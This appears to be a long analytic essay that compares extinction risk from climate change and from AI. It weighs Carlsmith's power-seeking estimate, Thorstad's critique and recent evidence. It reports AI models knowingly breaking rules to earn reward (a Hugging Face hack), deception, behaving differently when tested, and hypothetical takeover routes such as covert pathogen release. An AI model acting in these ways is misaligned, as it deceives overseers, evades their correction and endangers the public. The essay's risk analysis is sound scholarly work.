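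It is hard to show that AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer described his team's attempt, which started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI system launched all of them. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team also did not think AI could cause extinction by accelerating ordinary climate change.

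Two routes to extinction remained open. An AI system might release a combination of engineered pathogens and then find a way to kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Or it might arrange the secret manufacture of a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, enough to make the whole Earth uninhabitable. For either plan, it would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks this would be immensely hard but does not rule it out.

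The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that an AI system that had permanently taken control would not need to hurry. Stored food and remote islands protect people from a temporary disaster, but they are a much poorer defence against an opponent with unlimited time. This is a good answer about the last step to extinction, but it assumes that the system has already taken lasting control, which is the part of the scenario with the least evidence behind it.

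In the formula, climate change has a c close to 1 and apparently a very small e. For misaligned AI, e could be large, but nobody has a well-founded value for c or g. Extinction requires all three steps, so a large e doesn't show that extinction is likely without evidence about c and g.

The defenders' reply removes an objection to ranking AI first, that well-documented climate harm should produce a high extinction estimate. It does not establish any probability for AI, so it supports less than defenders sometimes want. Someone could accept every step of the reply and still agree with Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million.

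### The Gates memo

The same distinction caused a public argument in October 2025, before that year's United Nations climate summit in Brazil. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a major funder of clean energy and global health, wrote a memo to the delegates called *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025). He attacked a "doomsday view" that climate change will soon "decimate civilization", and answered that warming "will not lead to humanity's demise". Within two short paragraphs he moved from the ruin of civilisation to the end of the species, but showing that people will survive does not show that civilisation will.

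Climate scientists mostly accepted Gates's claim about human survival but objected to his framing. Katharine Hayhoe told a panel, transcribed in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), that Gates was "not wrong" and that she had never seen a paper predicting human extinction from climate change in this century or the next couple. She called his argument a straw man because scientists were warning about suffering that increases with every tenth of a degree. Zeke Hausfather called extinction a "ridiculously high bar" for any problem and named a giant asteroid as one of the few things that might meet it. Hulme (2025), in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, was friendlier to Gates and described the risk as real but "not existential".

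Hayhoe was right about scientists' papers, but some people do hold the doomsday view Gates described. 80,000 Hours cite a finding that over half of young people worldwide worry that climate change has doomed humanity. The blog MasterResource quotes Joe Romm, a climate writer at the University of Pennsylvania, as replying that warming "could well 'decimate civilization'". Romm was defending the claim about civilisation, which Gates had not addressed in his sentence about humanity's demise.

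Donald Trump made the opposite mistake, treating evidence against extinction as evidence of safety. McKibben's *Climate Gates* recounts that the president announced he had "won the War on the Climate Change Hoax" and that Gates had admitted being wrong. But Gates had written that climate change was a very important problem.

Gates wanted the world to deal with climate change, disease and poverty "in proportion to the suffering they cause". He did not rank them by their chance of ending humanity. SDG News' *Bill Gates to World Leaders* (2025) reports that he told reporters he would accept another tenth of a degree of warming in exchange for eradicating malaria. Malaria ranks near the top by his measure, but it would hardly count in a table of existential risks like Ord's.

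Hayhoe disputed the choice itself, saying that people like Gates picture climate change as one more bucket to fill, after poverty, hunger and disease, when it is the hole in all the other buckets. Hausfather had some sympathy with Gates, since rich countries had cut spending on vaccines and malaria control, but he doubted that cutting climate budgets would restore that spending. Most of the world's spending on clean energy goes on building and buying it in middle-income countries, and a government that cancelled a wind farm would not necessarily spend the savings on malaria control.

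## What the worst climate cases would do to humanity

Ord breaks climate risk into how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. Scientists have become more confident about emissions and warming since he wrote *The Precipice*. They know far less about how societies would fare on a much hotter planet, and most of the disagreement over extinction is about that.

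### Where emissions are heading

Each year, a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report compares countries' emissions with their pledges. The October 2026 edition projects 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100 on current policies, and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8°C on current policies, down from 3.1°C a year earlier. Emissions have not started to fall, but they have grown by about 0.8% a year since 2016, roughly half the rate between 1990 and 2015, according to figures in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

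This slowdown led to the first of Ord's two downward revisions. Climate scientists used to work with four emissions paths, and many of the most severe forecasts came from the highest, RCP8.5. Ord thinks it is now clear that the world is not on that path and is heading somewhere between the lowest two. Much of the existential risk came from the top of the range, so removing those cases matters more to his risk estimate than a small improvement in the most likely outcome.

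### How strongly the planet responds

If nothing else changed, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change too. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling, includes these feedbacks, and the IPCC's best estimate is 3°C. Each further doubling adds roughly the same amount again:

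eventual warming = sensitivity × log₂(C ÷ 278)

Here C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, and 278 is the pre-industrial level.

| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Sensitivity 2.5°C | Sensitivity 3°C | Sensitivity 4°C | Sensitivity 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 (one doubling) | 2.5°C | 3°C | 4°C | 5°C |
| 1,300 | 5.6°C | 6.7°C | 8.9°C | 11.1°C |
| 2,000 | 7.1°C | 8.5°C | 11.4°C | 14.2°C |

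The formula leaves out other gases and treats sensitivity as constant, though it may change as the planet heats. The full warming would also take centuries. Still, the table shows why the upper end of the sensitivity range matters so much to anyone worried about extinction.

Ord's other revision concerns the upper end of the range for climate sensitivity. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report now gives only a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C. Lower emissions made the world safer, while the new sensitivity range showed that it had already been safer than people feared.

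Kemp et al.'s *Climate Endgame* cites the same IPCC report for an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, which is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's own ranges. The IPCC puts at least 66% of the probability between 2.5°C and 4°C. If the rest is split evenly, at most 17% lies above 4°C. The chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C should therefore be between 5% and 17%, perhaps around 10%.

The 18% may come from a 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, which the IPCC built on. In the summary that 80,000 Hours quotes, the assessment's main calculation gives only a 5% chance of a value above 4.7°C. When Sherwood and colleagues varied their assumptions, the top of their two-thirds range rose as high as 4.5°C, which would leave about a 17% chance of a value above 4.5°C. A figure near 18% is defensible as a pessimistic test, but it isn't the IPCC's conclusion.

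### Signs of faster warming

Several studies published after both of Ord's revisions point in the opposite direction. In March 2026, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf estimated that warming since 2015 has averaged about 0.35°C per decade, compared with around 0.2°C earlier, after removing the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the solar cycle (Space Daily, *The danger now is not only that the planet is warming*, 2026). The acceleration appeared in five temperature datasets with more than 98% certainty, according to *Global Warming Accelerates Sharply, New Study Finds* (2026).

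Sinclair (2026), in *Big if True*, quotes another 2026 paper that found warming of 0.40°C per decade for 2011 to 2025. He advises caution because that period includes the big El Niño of 2015–16 and follows years of unusually slow warming. He adds that Zeke Hausfather's estimate was only 0.26 to 0.28°C, and that the climate scientist Andrew Dessler wanted about thirty years of data before drawing firm conclusions. These studies also analyse largely the same temperature records, so their findings aren't independent.

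If warming is about 1.4°C today, a steady 0.2°C per decade would bring it to about 2.9°C by 2100, and a steady 0.35°C per decade would bring it to about 4°C. That difference would be terrible for many people, but 4°C is far below the temperatures in extinction scenarios. A faster rate also doesn't prove that climate sensitivity, the amount of warming a given rise in carbon dioxide causes, is higher. Ships and power stations now emit less of the sulphate pollution that reflects sunlight, and this reduction speeds up warming for a while whatever the sensitivity is.

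### The hottest case

80,000 Hours' worst case assumes that people burn all the fossil fuel they could ever extract. Burning the amount they assume would cause about 7°C of warming by 2100, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9°C. The ground holds about 18,600 billion tonnes of carbon in fossil fuels, but most of it can't be extracted. The lowest estimate of the recoverable part is about 1,040 billion tonnes, little more than a third of what 80,000 Hours assume.

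Losing clouds could then make warming much worse. Stratocumulus clouds shade large parts of the oceans by reflecting sunlight back into space. In one set of simulations, they break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, and their loss adds about 8°C of warming. Many scientists think the model is far too simple, but there is no consensus.

80,000 Hours give the total as "something like 13°C", although their components, 6 to 7°C from emissions and 8°C from clouds, add up to 14 or 15°C. In a note in the profile, they allow for 15°C if people kept burning fuel after the clouds broke up. They call this extremely unlikely and think the reasons for expecting humanity to survive 13°C would still apply.

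Other feedbacks look smaller or slower. 80,000 Hours estimates that thawing permafrost could add about one degree. The IPCC expects methane trapped under the sea floor to escape over centuries or millennia.

### Heat, sea level and food at 13°C

People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Scientists measure this limit with the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature to which evaporating water can cool a surface. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, the body can't shed its own heat, and people die within hours even in the shade. In a 2010 study cited by 80,000 Hours, Sherwood and Huber calculated that some regions would begin to cross this limit at about 7°C of global warming. At 11 or 12°C, the affected regions would include the places where most people now live.

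At 13°C of warming, even regions that are now temperate would be too hot for outdoor work for about half the year. 80,000 Hours expects people to survive by moving to cooler places and using air conditioning and better buildings. But air conditioning requires reliable electricity, which many of the hottest countries lack, so this is a better argument that some people would survive than that most would.

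Rising seas threaten cities more than they threaten humanity's survival. The IPCC projects about one metre of rise by 2100 with 5°C of warming, or two metres in the worst case, and cannot rule out more than 15 metres by 2300 if warming reaches about 6°C. A rise of one metre would displace around half a billion people if nobody built defences. The IPCC estimates that with defences, even two metres would displace only hundreds of thousands. 80,000 Hours found no models of sea level at 13°C of warming, so its claim that most land would stay dry assumes the loss of all the polar ice.

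The argument that humanity would survive extreme warming is weakest on food. More than 10°C of warming would probably destroy farming in India and places with a similar climate. One expert's best guess, given to 80,000 Hours, was that drought and failed farming would kill hundreds of millions of people in a world 13°C hotter. That seems low, since India alone has more than 1.4 billion people, who could survive only if other countries fed them or took them in. 80,000 Hours also relies on the IPCC's confidence that adaptation will limit the risks to food, but the IPCC had very few studies of catastrophic warming to assess.

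Extinction, however, would require farming and every other source of food to fail everywhere. If cooler regions could feed 1% of today's population, 80 million people would survive. The physical evidence therefore gives good reason to expect survivors, but much less reason to expect civilisation to remain intact.

### Whether farming could survive 15°C

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill claimed that even 15°C of warming would not push temperatures past the lethal limits for crops in most regions. In Torres's article, a climate scientist called this claim "complete nonsense".

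The claim is narrower than it sounds, because a plant can survive heat in which it won't produce a harvest. The crop research that 80,000 Hours cites gives separate temperature limits for leaf, shoot and root growth and for death in rice, wheat and maize. Farming also needs rain at the right time and people who can work outside. A map of places where maize would stay alive could therefore include many where nobody could make a living growing it. Counting regions is also misleading, because so many people live in the hot ones.

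MacAskill was asking whether warming would end civilisation, not whether agriculture would carry on much as before. His critics are probably right that agriculture as people know it would fail, but warming would also open up land that is now too cold to farm. To show that extinction would follow, the critics would have to explain why the far north and south could not feed anyone. 80,000 Hours admits it has studied 15°C of warming less than 13°C, so neither side has much evidence about what farmers could grow.

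### The case for studying catastrophe

Kemp and his co-authors think this lack of evidence is the problem. They cite text-mining studies, which count how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming, to argue that the reports cover warming of 3°C or more too little given how likely it is. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 9% had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects such as famine or conflict. Kemp and his co-authors suggest several causes: the Paris Agreement drew attention to 1.5°C and 2°C, complicated risks are hard to study, and climate scientists dislike sounding alarmist.

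In *Climate Endgame*, they give four reasons to worry about a global catastrophe:

- Climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions. Carbon is now entering the air faster than at any known time in the geological record.
- Warming could directly set off other disasters, such as wars between countries or outbreaks of disease.
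- Food shortages, lost land and economic damage could combine until many systems fail at the same time, as banks did in the financial crisis of 2007–08.
- A hotter world might be unable to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, even if it could cope with the heat alone.

The historical record is alarming, but it doesn't show that people would die out, since societies have collapsed many times and left survivors. Kemp and his co-authors themselves urge care in drawing lessons from the distant past. Their fourth reason is especially relevant to existential risk because warming would only have to prevent recovery from a collapse, not kill everyone.

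By their best-known estimate, the chance that the four leading maize regions lose more than 10% of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Countries can cover a rare bad harvest from reserves, but not losses nearly every year, so farmers would have to change what they grow and where. Even so, losing a little over 10% of one crop would cause high prices and hunger, far short of starvation for everyone.

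Kemp and his co-authors also mapped places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C, where about 30 million people live today. In their scenario, about 2 billion people would live in such places by around 2070. Many of these places are in countries with fragile governments, and some are in nuclear-armed states.

"Climate Endgame" does not estimate the probability of extinction. It proposes an IPCC special report on catastrophic warming so that researchers will study it properly. 80,000 Hours cites the fact that the IPCC does not mention the end of civilisation, but this is not very reassuring until that research has been done.

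### The reply and the answer

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that catastrophe deserves study but denied that scientists neglect it. About half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts are of the highest emissions paths, which many researchers now consider implausible. Burgess and his colleagues also criticised Kemp and his co-authors for using a scenario in which the world has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100.

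The criticism of that scenario's emissions is fair, but much of the heat on the map could still arrive later. The scenario reaches 2.8°C in about 2070, and UNEP expects the same warming by 2100 on current policies, about thirty years later. The estimate of 2 billion people is less secure because it also depends on the scenario's rapid population growth.

Burgess and colleagues favoured a middle scenario, with 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. They cited estimates that this would cause economic damage of about 2% to 15% of world output. Even in a pessimistic scenario for growth, they expected income per person to more than double in most countries, so a 15% loss would still leave people about 70% richer than today. They warned that predictions of doom can also do harm, citing the fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s that encouraged forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy.

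Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting scenarios is a poor measure of research into catastrophe, because a study can use a high emissions path without addressing famine, war or collapse. They added that the planet could reach high temperatures on lower emissions if it responds more strongly than expected, and that economic models are a poor guide to extreme losses. They have the stronger argument on this last point, since an average fall in output is little help in judging whether a drought might lead to a war.

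They then divided the danger into five layers: emissions, the planet's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of a disaster somewhere is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

But the 99% is invented, and the formula assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. High emissions are not a catastrophe if the planet responds weakly or societies cope. If all five layers had to fail, the same inputs would give a probability of 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. Reality is presumably between these two assumptions, because a fragile society might collapse under moderate warming while a sturdy one might withstand a lot. The calculation is a reasonable argument against looking only at temperature, but the 5% is not an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, let alone extinction.

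### Where the direct and indirect figures come from

80,000 Hours calls its estimate of direct extinction risk, less than 1 in 1,000,000, a guess and shows no calculation for it. The estimate depends on its view that even 13°C of warming would leave survivors, and on the assumption that unknown errors in climate science mostly cancel out. In an invented example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people burn all the recoverable fossil fuel, a 1 in 10 chance that the clouds then break up, and a 1 in 100 chance that everyone dies as a result. Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000,000. The last step matters most, and scientists have studied it least. If the chance that everyone dies were 1 in 5, the result would be 1 in 50,000.

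The profile's figure for indirect risk, 1 in 10,000, is about a hundred times its figure for direct risk, and physics does not determine that multiplier. Heat and sea level rise could pose a negligible direct risk of extinction while droughts still made nuclear war much more likely. An earlier version of the profile gave much the same account of heat and rising seas, but guessed 1 in 10,000 for direct risk and 1 in 1,000 for indirect risk. The profile later cut the direct guess by a factor of 100 and the indirect one by a factor of 10.

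Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, checked the indirect figure with a rough calculation. He put the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 directly and 1 in 1,000 indirectly, through its effects on other dangers. He thought climate change was probably responsible for much less than 10% of the chance of such a war, and used 1% as a trial value. Multiplying the indirect risk from nuclear war by 1% gives about 1 in 100,000. Hilton admitted that this "seems a bit small" beside his indirect figure for climate change, 1 in 10,000, but he considered the two consistent because war between great powers and other dangers would add to the total.

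The calculation is easy to upset. Hilton described the 1% as the chance that climate change causes a nuclear war, but the multiplication needs the share of nuclear risk that climate change accounts for. Suppose there is a 20% chance of nuclear war this century, and a 1% chance of one that climate change causes. Climate's share is then 5%, and the result rises fivefold:

| Existential risk through nuclear war | Climate's share of it | Climate's contribution |
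|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Hilton) | 1% (Hilton) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

There is little evidence to choose between these rows. A war between the United States and China or Russia would more likely start over Taiwan, Ukraine or a false alarm than because of climate change. Climate change could more plausibly contribute to a war between India and Pakistan. Some researchers think water shortages could worsen the conflict over Kashmir, though 80,000 Hours is not sure they are right.

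Hilton also argued that these scenarios require many unlikely events in sequence, and that a large catastrophe is a long way from an existential one. Both points are good reasons to expect a low number, but they don't show whether it should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. He put the risk from AI at about 1%, a hundred times his indirect climate figure. If his AI figure is sound, the risk from AI is ten times even the highest climate result in the table.

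## How much evidence there is for catastrophe from AI

Hilton's 1% estimate for AI and Ord's 1 in 10 are both judgements, and critics say there is little evidence for either. Their complaint is fair about some steps in the argument but wrong about others.

AI could ruin humanity's future in several ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment and from systemic risks, where no single system misbehaves but people gradually lose control of their economy and politics. Most of the argument over Ord's figure is about misalignment. For that to end in catastrophe, AI systems must become capable enough to be dangerous and acquire aims nobody intended, people must fail to notice or correct this, and the result must be permanent.

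### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of each step. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He worries about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

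| What has to happen by 2070 | Probability if everything above it happens | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
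| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%. The first two rows have become easier to accept since he wrote them, because AI companies now compete to sell systems that plan and act. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives a total of 9.9%.

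Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable". When he tried optimistic and pessimistic inputs, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI, and that detailed pictures of the future like his usually turn out wrong.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give an answer that is too high or too low. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the answer. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing his argument into three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted the check was weak because he was already used to thinking of the argument in six steps. The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that could happen without one of the steps, and all misuse.

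To get from 5% to Thorstad's 1 in 5 million, each of Carlsmith's six probabilities would have to be about eight times too high. If the first two are now close to certain and the last stays at 95%, the other three would each have to be about eighty times too high. So the disagreement is mostly about whether capable systems would seek power and whether people could stop them.

### What the systems can do

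Evidence about capability is the strongest part of the case. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December, says that researchers at each company, independently testing unreleased models, found flaws in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they are withholding their methods and have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

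An earlier case shows the work involved more clearly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, effectively halved its key strength in 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone was using it to protect real systems.

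OpenAI also said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company said only trusted testers would get the model's most powerful hacking abilities at first.

The same generation of models does much worse at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a person's. The models had to gather context and use tools on their own. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the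 six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt.

A system that is poor at office work could still be dangerous by Carlsmith's definition, which requires it to outperform the best humans at only some tasks that bring power. Hacking is one of his examples, and a model that finds flaws experts had missed for years is at least close to outperforming them at it. But taking power from humanity and keeping it would require a system to manage many different jobs for a long time without anyone correcting its mistakes. Epoch's tasks are probably a better guide to that ability than a mathematics problem, and models are still unreliable at them, though improving quickly.

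### Cheating and rule-breaking

Researchers have known for years that AI systems can follow an instruction literally while defeating its purpose. In one early example, an agent whose reward depended on seeing no dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. The early examples involved toy systems, and a sceptic could reasonably expect the problem to disappear once models understood what people meant.

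The problem hasn't disappeared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the investigations of that incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules meant to constrain them in order to earn a reward. This is more worrying than the case of the agent with the bucket, which had no idea what its designers wanted, because a better understanding of a rule would not prevent a system from knowingly breaking it.

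One incident can't show how often AI systems break rules, and the rate matters a great deal. If a model cheated on 1 task in 1,000, someone who checked fifty tasks would probably see no cheating, but a million tasks would produce about 1,000 cases. If another company's model cheated on half its tasks, the difference would suggest that developers can do a lot to control the behaviour, which would be encouraging.

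Rendall and colleagues also point to examples of deception in current systems. A false answer may be a mistake rather than deception. Grey and Segerie count an output as deceptive only if it doesn't match what the model's internal state suggests, which excludes behaviour that merely surprised people.

Unintended behaviour has been observed in the most capable AI systems, but nobody has observed a system with a lasting aim of its own that it pursues from one task to the next at people's expense. An agent that cheats to finish a task may have no aim once the task is over, if it can be said to have aims at all.

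### Whether capable systems would seek power

The usual bridge from cheating to catastrophe is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any aim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk run together three claims of very different strength:

- Power would help agents with many different aims to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
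- Many are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last leads to catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders of the argument have to show that AI systems would care so little about anything else that they would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

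Thorstad grants that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. Even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count. But he thinks the known examples of unintended aims fall far short of the misalignment needed for catastrophe, and that many of them involve very simple systems. Language models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

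He also examines a mathematical result that people often cite as proof of power-seeking. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power an agent has in a given state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to later rewards. The average is over the different rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that a state leading to more possible futures has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. An agent that has been switched off has only one future, so staying on gives it at least as much power under most shufflings.

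In a simplified case, an agent can settle in any one of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and rewards are assigned to the states at random. Being switched off is then the best state in only 1 case out of 10. Thorstad objects by replacing the off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and the other nine stay as they were, the best state is in Dreamland 91% of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that all 90 states are effectively the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict what an agent would do.

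Training also doesn't give AI systems random aims. As Thorstad puts it, there are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road and only one or two ways to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

This reply to the theorem is convincing, and it means the argument for catastrophe has no proof. His evidence that language models are safe is much weaker. A model's answer to a hypothetical question shows that it can identify what people consider right, but the danger depends on how it acts. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking another company is wrong. Rendall and colleagues argue more generally that even a superintelligence that recognised moral truths might not act on them.

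They also argue that a system might use up resources that people need without setting out to rule anyone, as a dam builder floods an anthill without any ill will towards ants. And states will want AI that serves their own interests, so systems built to gather power may push aside those that aren't. These routes to disempowerment don't assume that a system finds world domination appealing, which is the assumption Thorstad finds so implausible.

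Thorstad asks whether a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power. Perhaps the best reply is that Carlsmith's argument needs only some of them to, just as banks need vaults even though most people wouldn't rob one. But the law-abiding majority usually catches bank robbers, and well-behaved AI systems might likewise help people stop a few bad ones. Whether they could depends on how capable the bad ones were and whether the others shared their faults, as copies of a single model might. Nobody has evidence on this at anything like the relevant scale.

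### Noticing, correcting and losing for good

So far, people have noticed AI systems misbehaving and done something about it, though sometimes late. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner. HAWK's withdrawal and the limits on Astra's hacking abilities are better examples, since people acted before anyone was hurt. But acting took fairly little sacrifice, and everyone involved could see the problem.

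Dangerous behaviour may become harder to detect. Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They also quote Rose Hadshar, whose 2023 paper *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* matched the evidence to Carlsmith's premises. She found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed no risk at all.

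Carlsmith expects plenty of warning before any trillion-dollar disaster, so in giving that step a 65% probability, he assumes that people will respond badly to the warnings. He is pessimistic partly because it is hard to get countries to cooperate, and he cites climate change as an example.

There is no direct evidence about permanent loss of control. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and the pandemic came nowhere near disempowering humanity. He thinks AI could be different because a power-seeking system would work against the people cleaning up, which a spill of nuclear waste doesn't do. That is a good reason to expect such a disaster to be harder to contain, but it doesn't establish how much harder, and the 40% is his guess.

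Defenders rely on analogy here. In a shorter version of his report, Carlsmith compares what AI companies are doing to creating "a second advanced species". The comparison with chimpanzees is similar, and in the original report he called it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, while people can shape the AI systems they build. Outcomes short of total defeat are also possible, such as people having to share power with systems they can't remove, though Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would last.

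### Misuse

Harm through misuse requires fewer assumptions, because the bad intentions come from people. Swoboda and colleagues say the main worry is that AI could make biological and chemical weapons available to far more people. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which a system for designing medicines generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. The system produced only computer designs, and making and using a weapon takes much more than that.

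*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial from February 2026, tested that practical part. It put 153 novices in a real laboratory and gave some of them help from AI models, which made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is some of the best evidence on either side of the AI debate because it measured what people could do. But the models were from mid-2025, so the results are already dated, and the trial provides little evidence of how AI might help a trained biologist.

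The cryptography results and Astra's threshold suggest that the evidence on cyberattacks points the other way, but breaking into computers is many steps away from killing everyone. Grey and Segerie count over 1,000 documented incidents of harm or near harm from AI, affecting from thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. Their threshold for a catastrophe is a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people.

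### The paper that found no precursors

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, made the strongest version of the claim that AI risk has no empirical basis. He wrote that a catastrophe would require sustained self-improvement by AI, strategic awareness, and misalignment that was lethal and impossible to fix. As of November 2025, he found no instance of any of these, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good first suggested that a machine might redesign itself into something far beyond human intelligence. He distinguished AI's observable dangers, such as lost jobs, bias and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence.

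Part of his evidence was weak when he published it. He reported that yearly gains on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose about fivefold, and took this as a sign of diminishing returns. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. He also argued mostly against the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion, which Carlsmith's argument doesn't need.

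Events in the year since have weakened some of his other claims. He described current models as "narrow" and saw their flaws as ordinary engineering problems, with failure rates falling every year. Since then, AI has found weaknesses in cryptography that experts had missed, and OpenAI's models have hacked another company. The ability to recognise a test is also at least a limited form of strategic awareness, and some of the research Rendall and colleagues cite for it came out before his paper.

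He is still right about the most important items. AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI, but no system has kept improving itself without people directing the process. No one has found a case of misalignment that was both lethal and impossible to correct.

El Louadi argued that the missing precursors should lower people's estimates of the danger. That reasoning is sound, but anyone who accepts it must also raise their estimate when a precursor appears. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of seeing AI agents knowingly break rules by now was 90% if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and 60% if it isn't. Seeing it happen gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises an estimate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 7, and Thorstad's 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 3.3 million. Had it not happened, the ratio would have been 0.25 (0.1 divided by 0.4), and the estimate of 1 in 10 would have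 dropped to about 1 in 37. On these numbers, people who started from either estimate should be a little more worried after the evidence of 2026, but their estimates would remain almost as far apart as before.

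## Applying fat-tail and deep-uncertainty arguments to both risks

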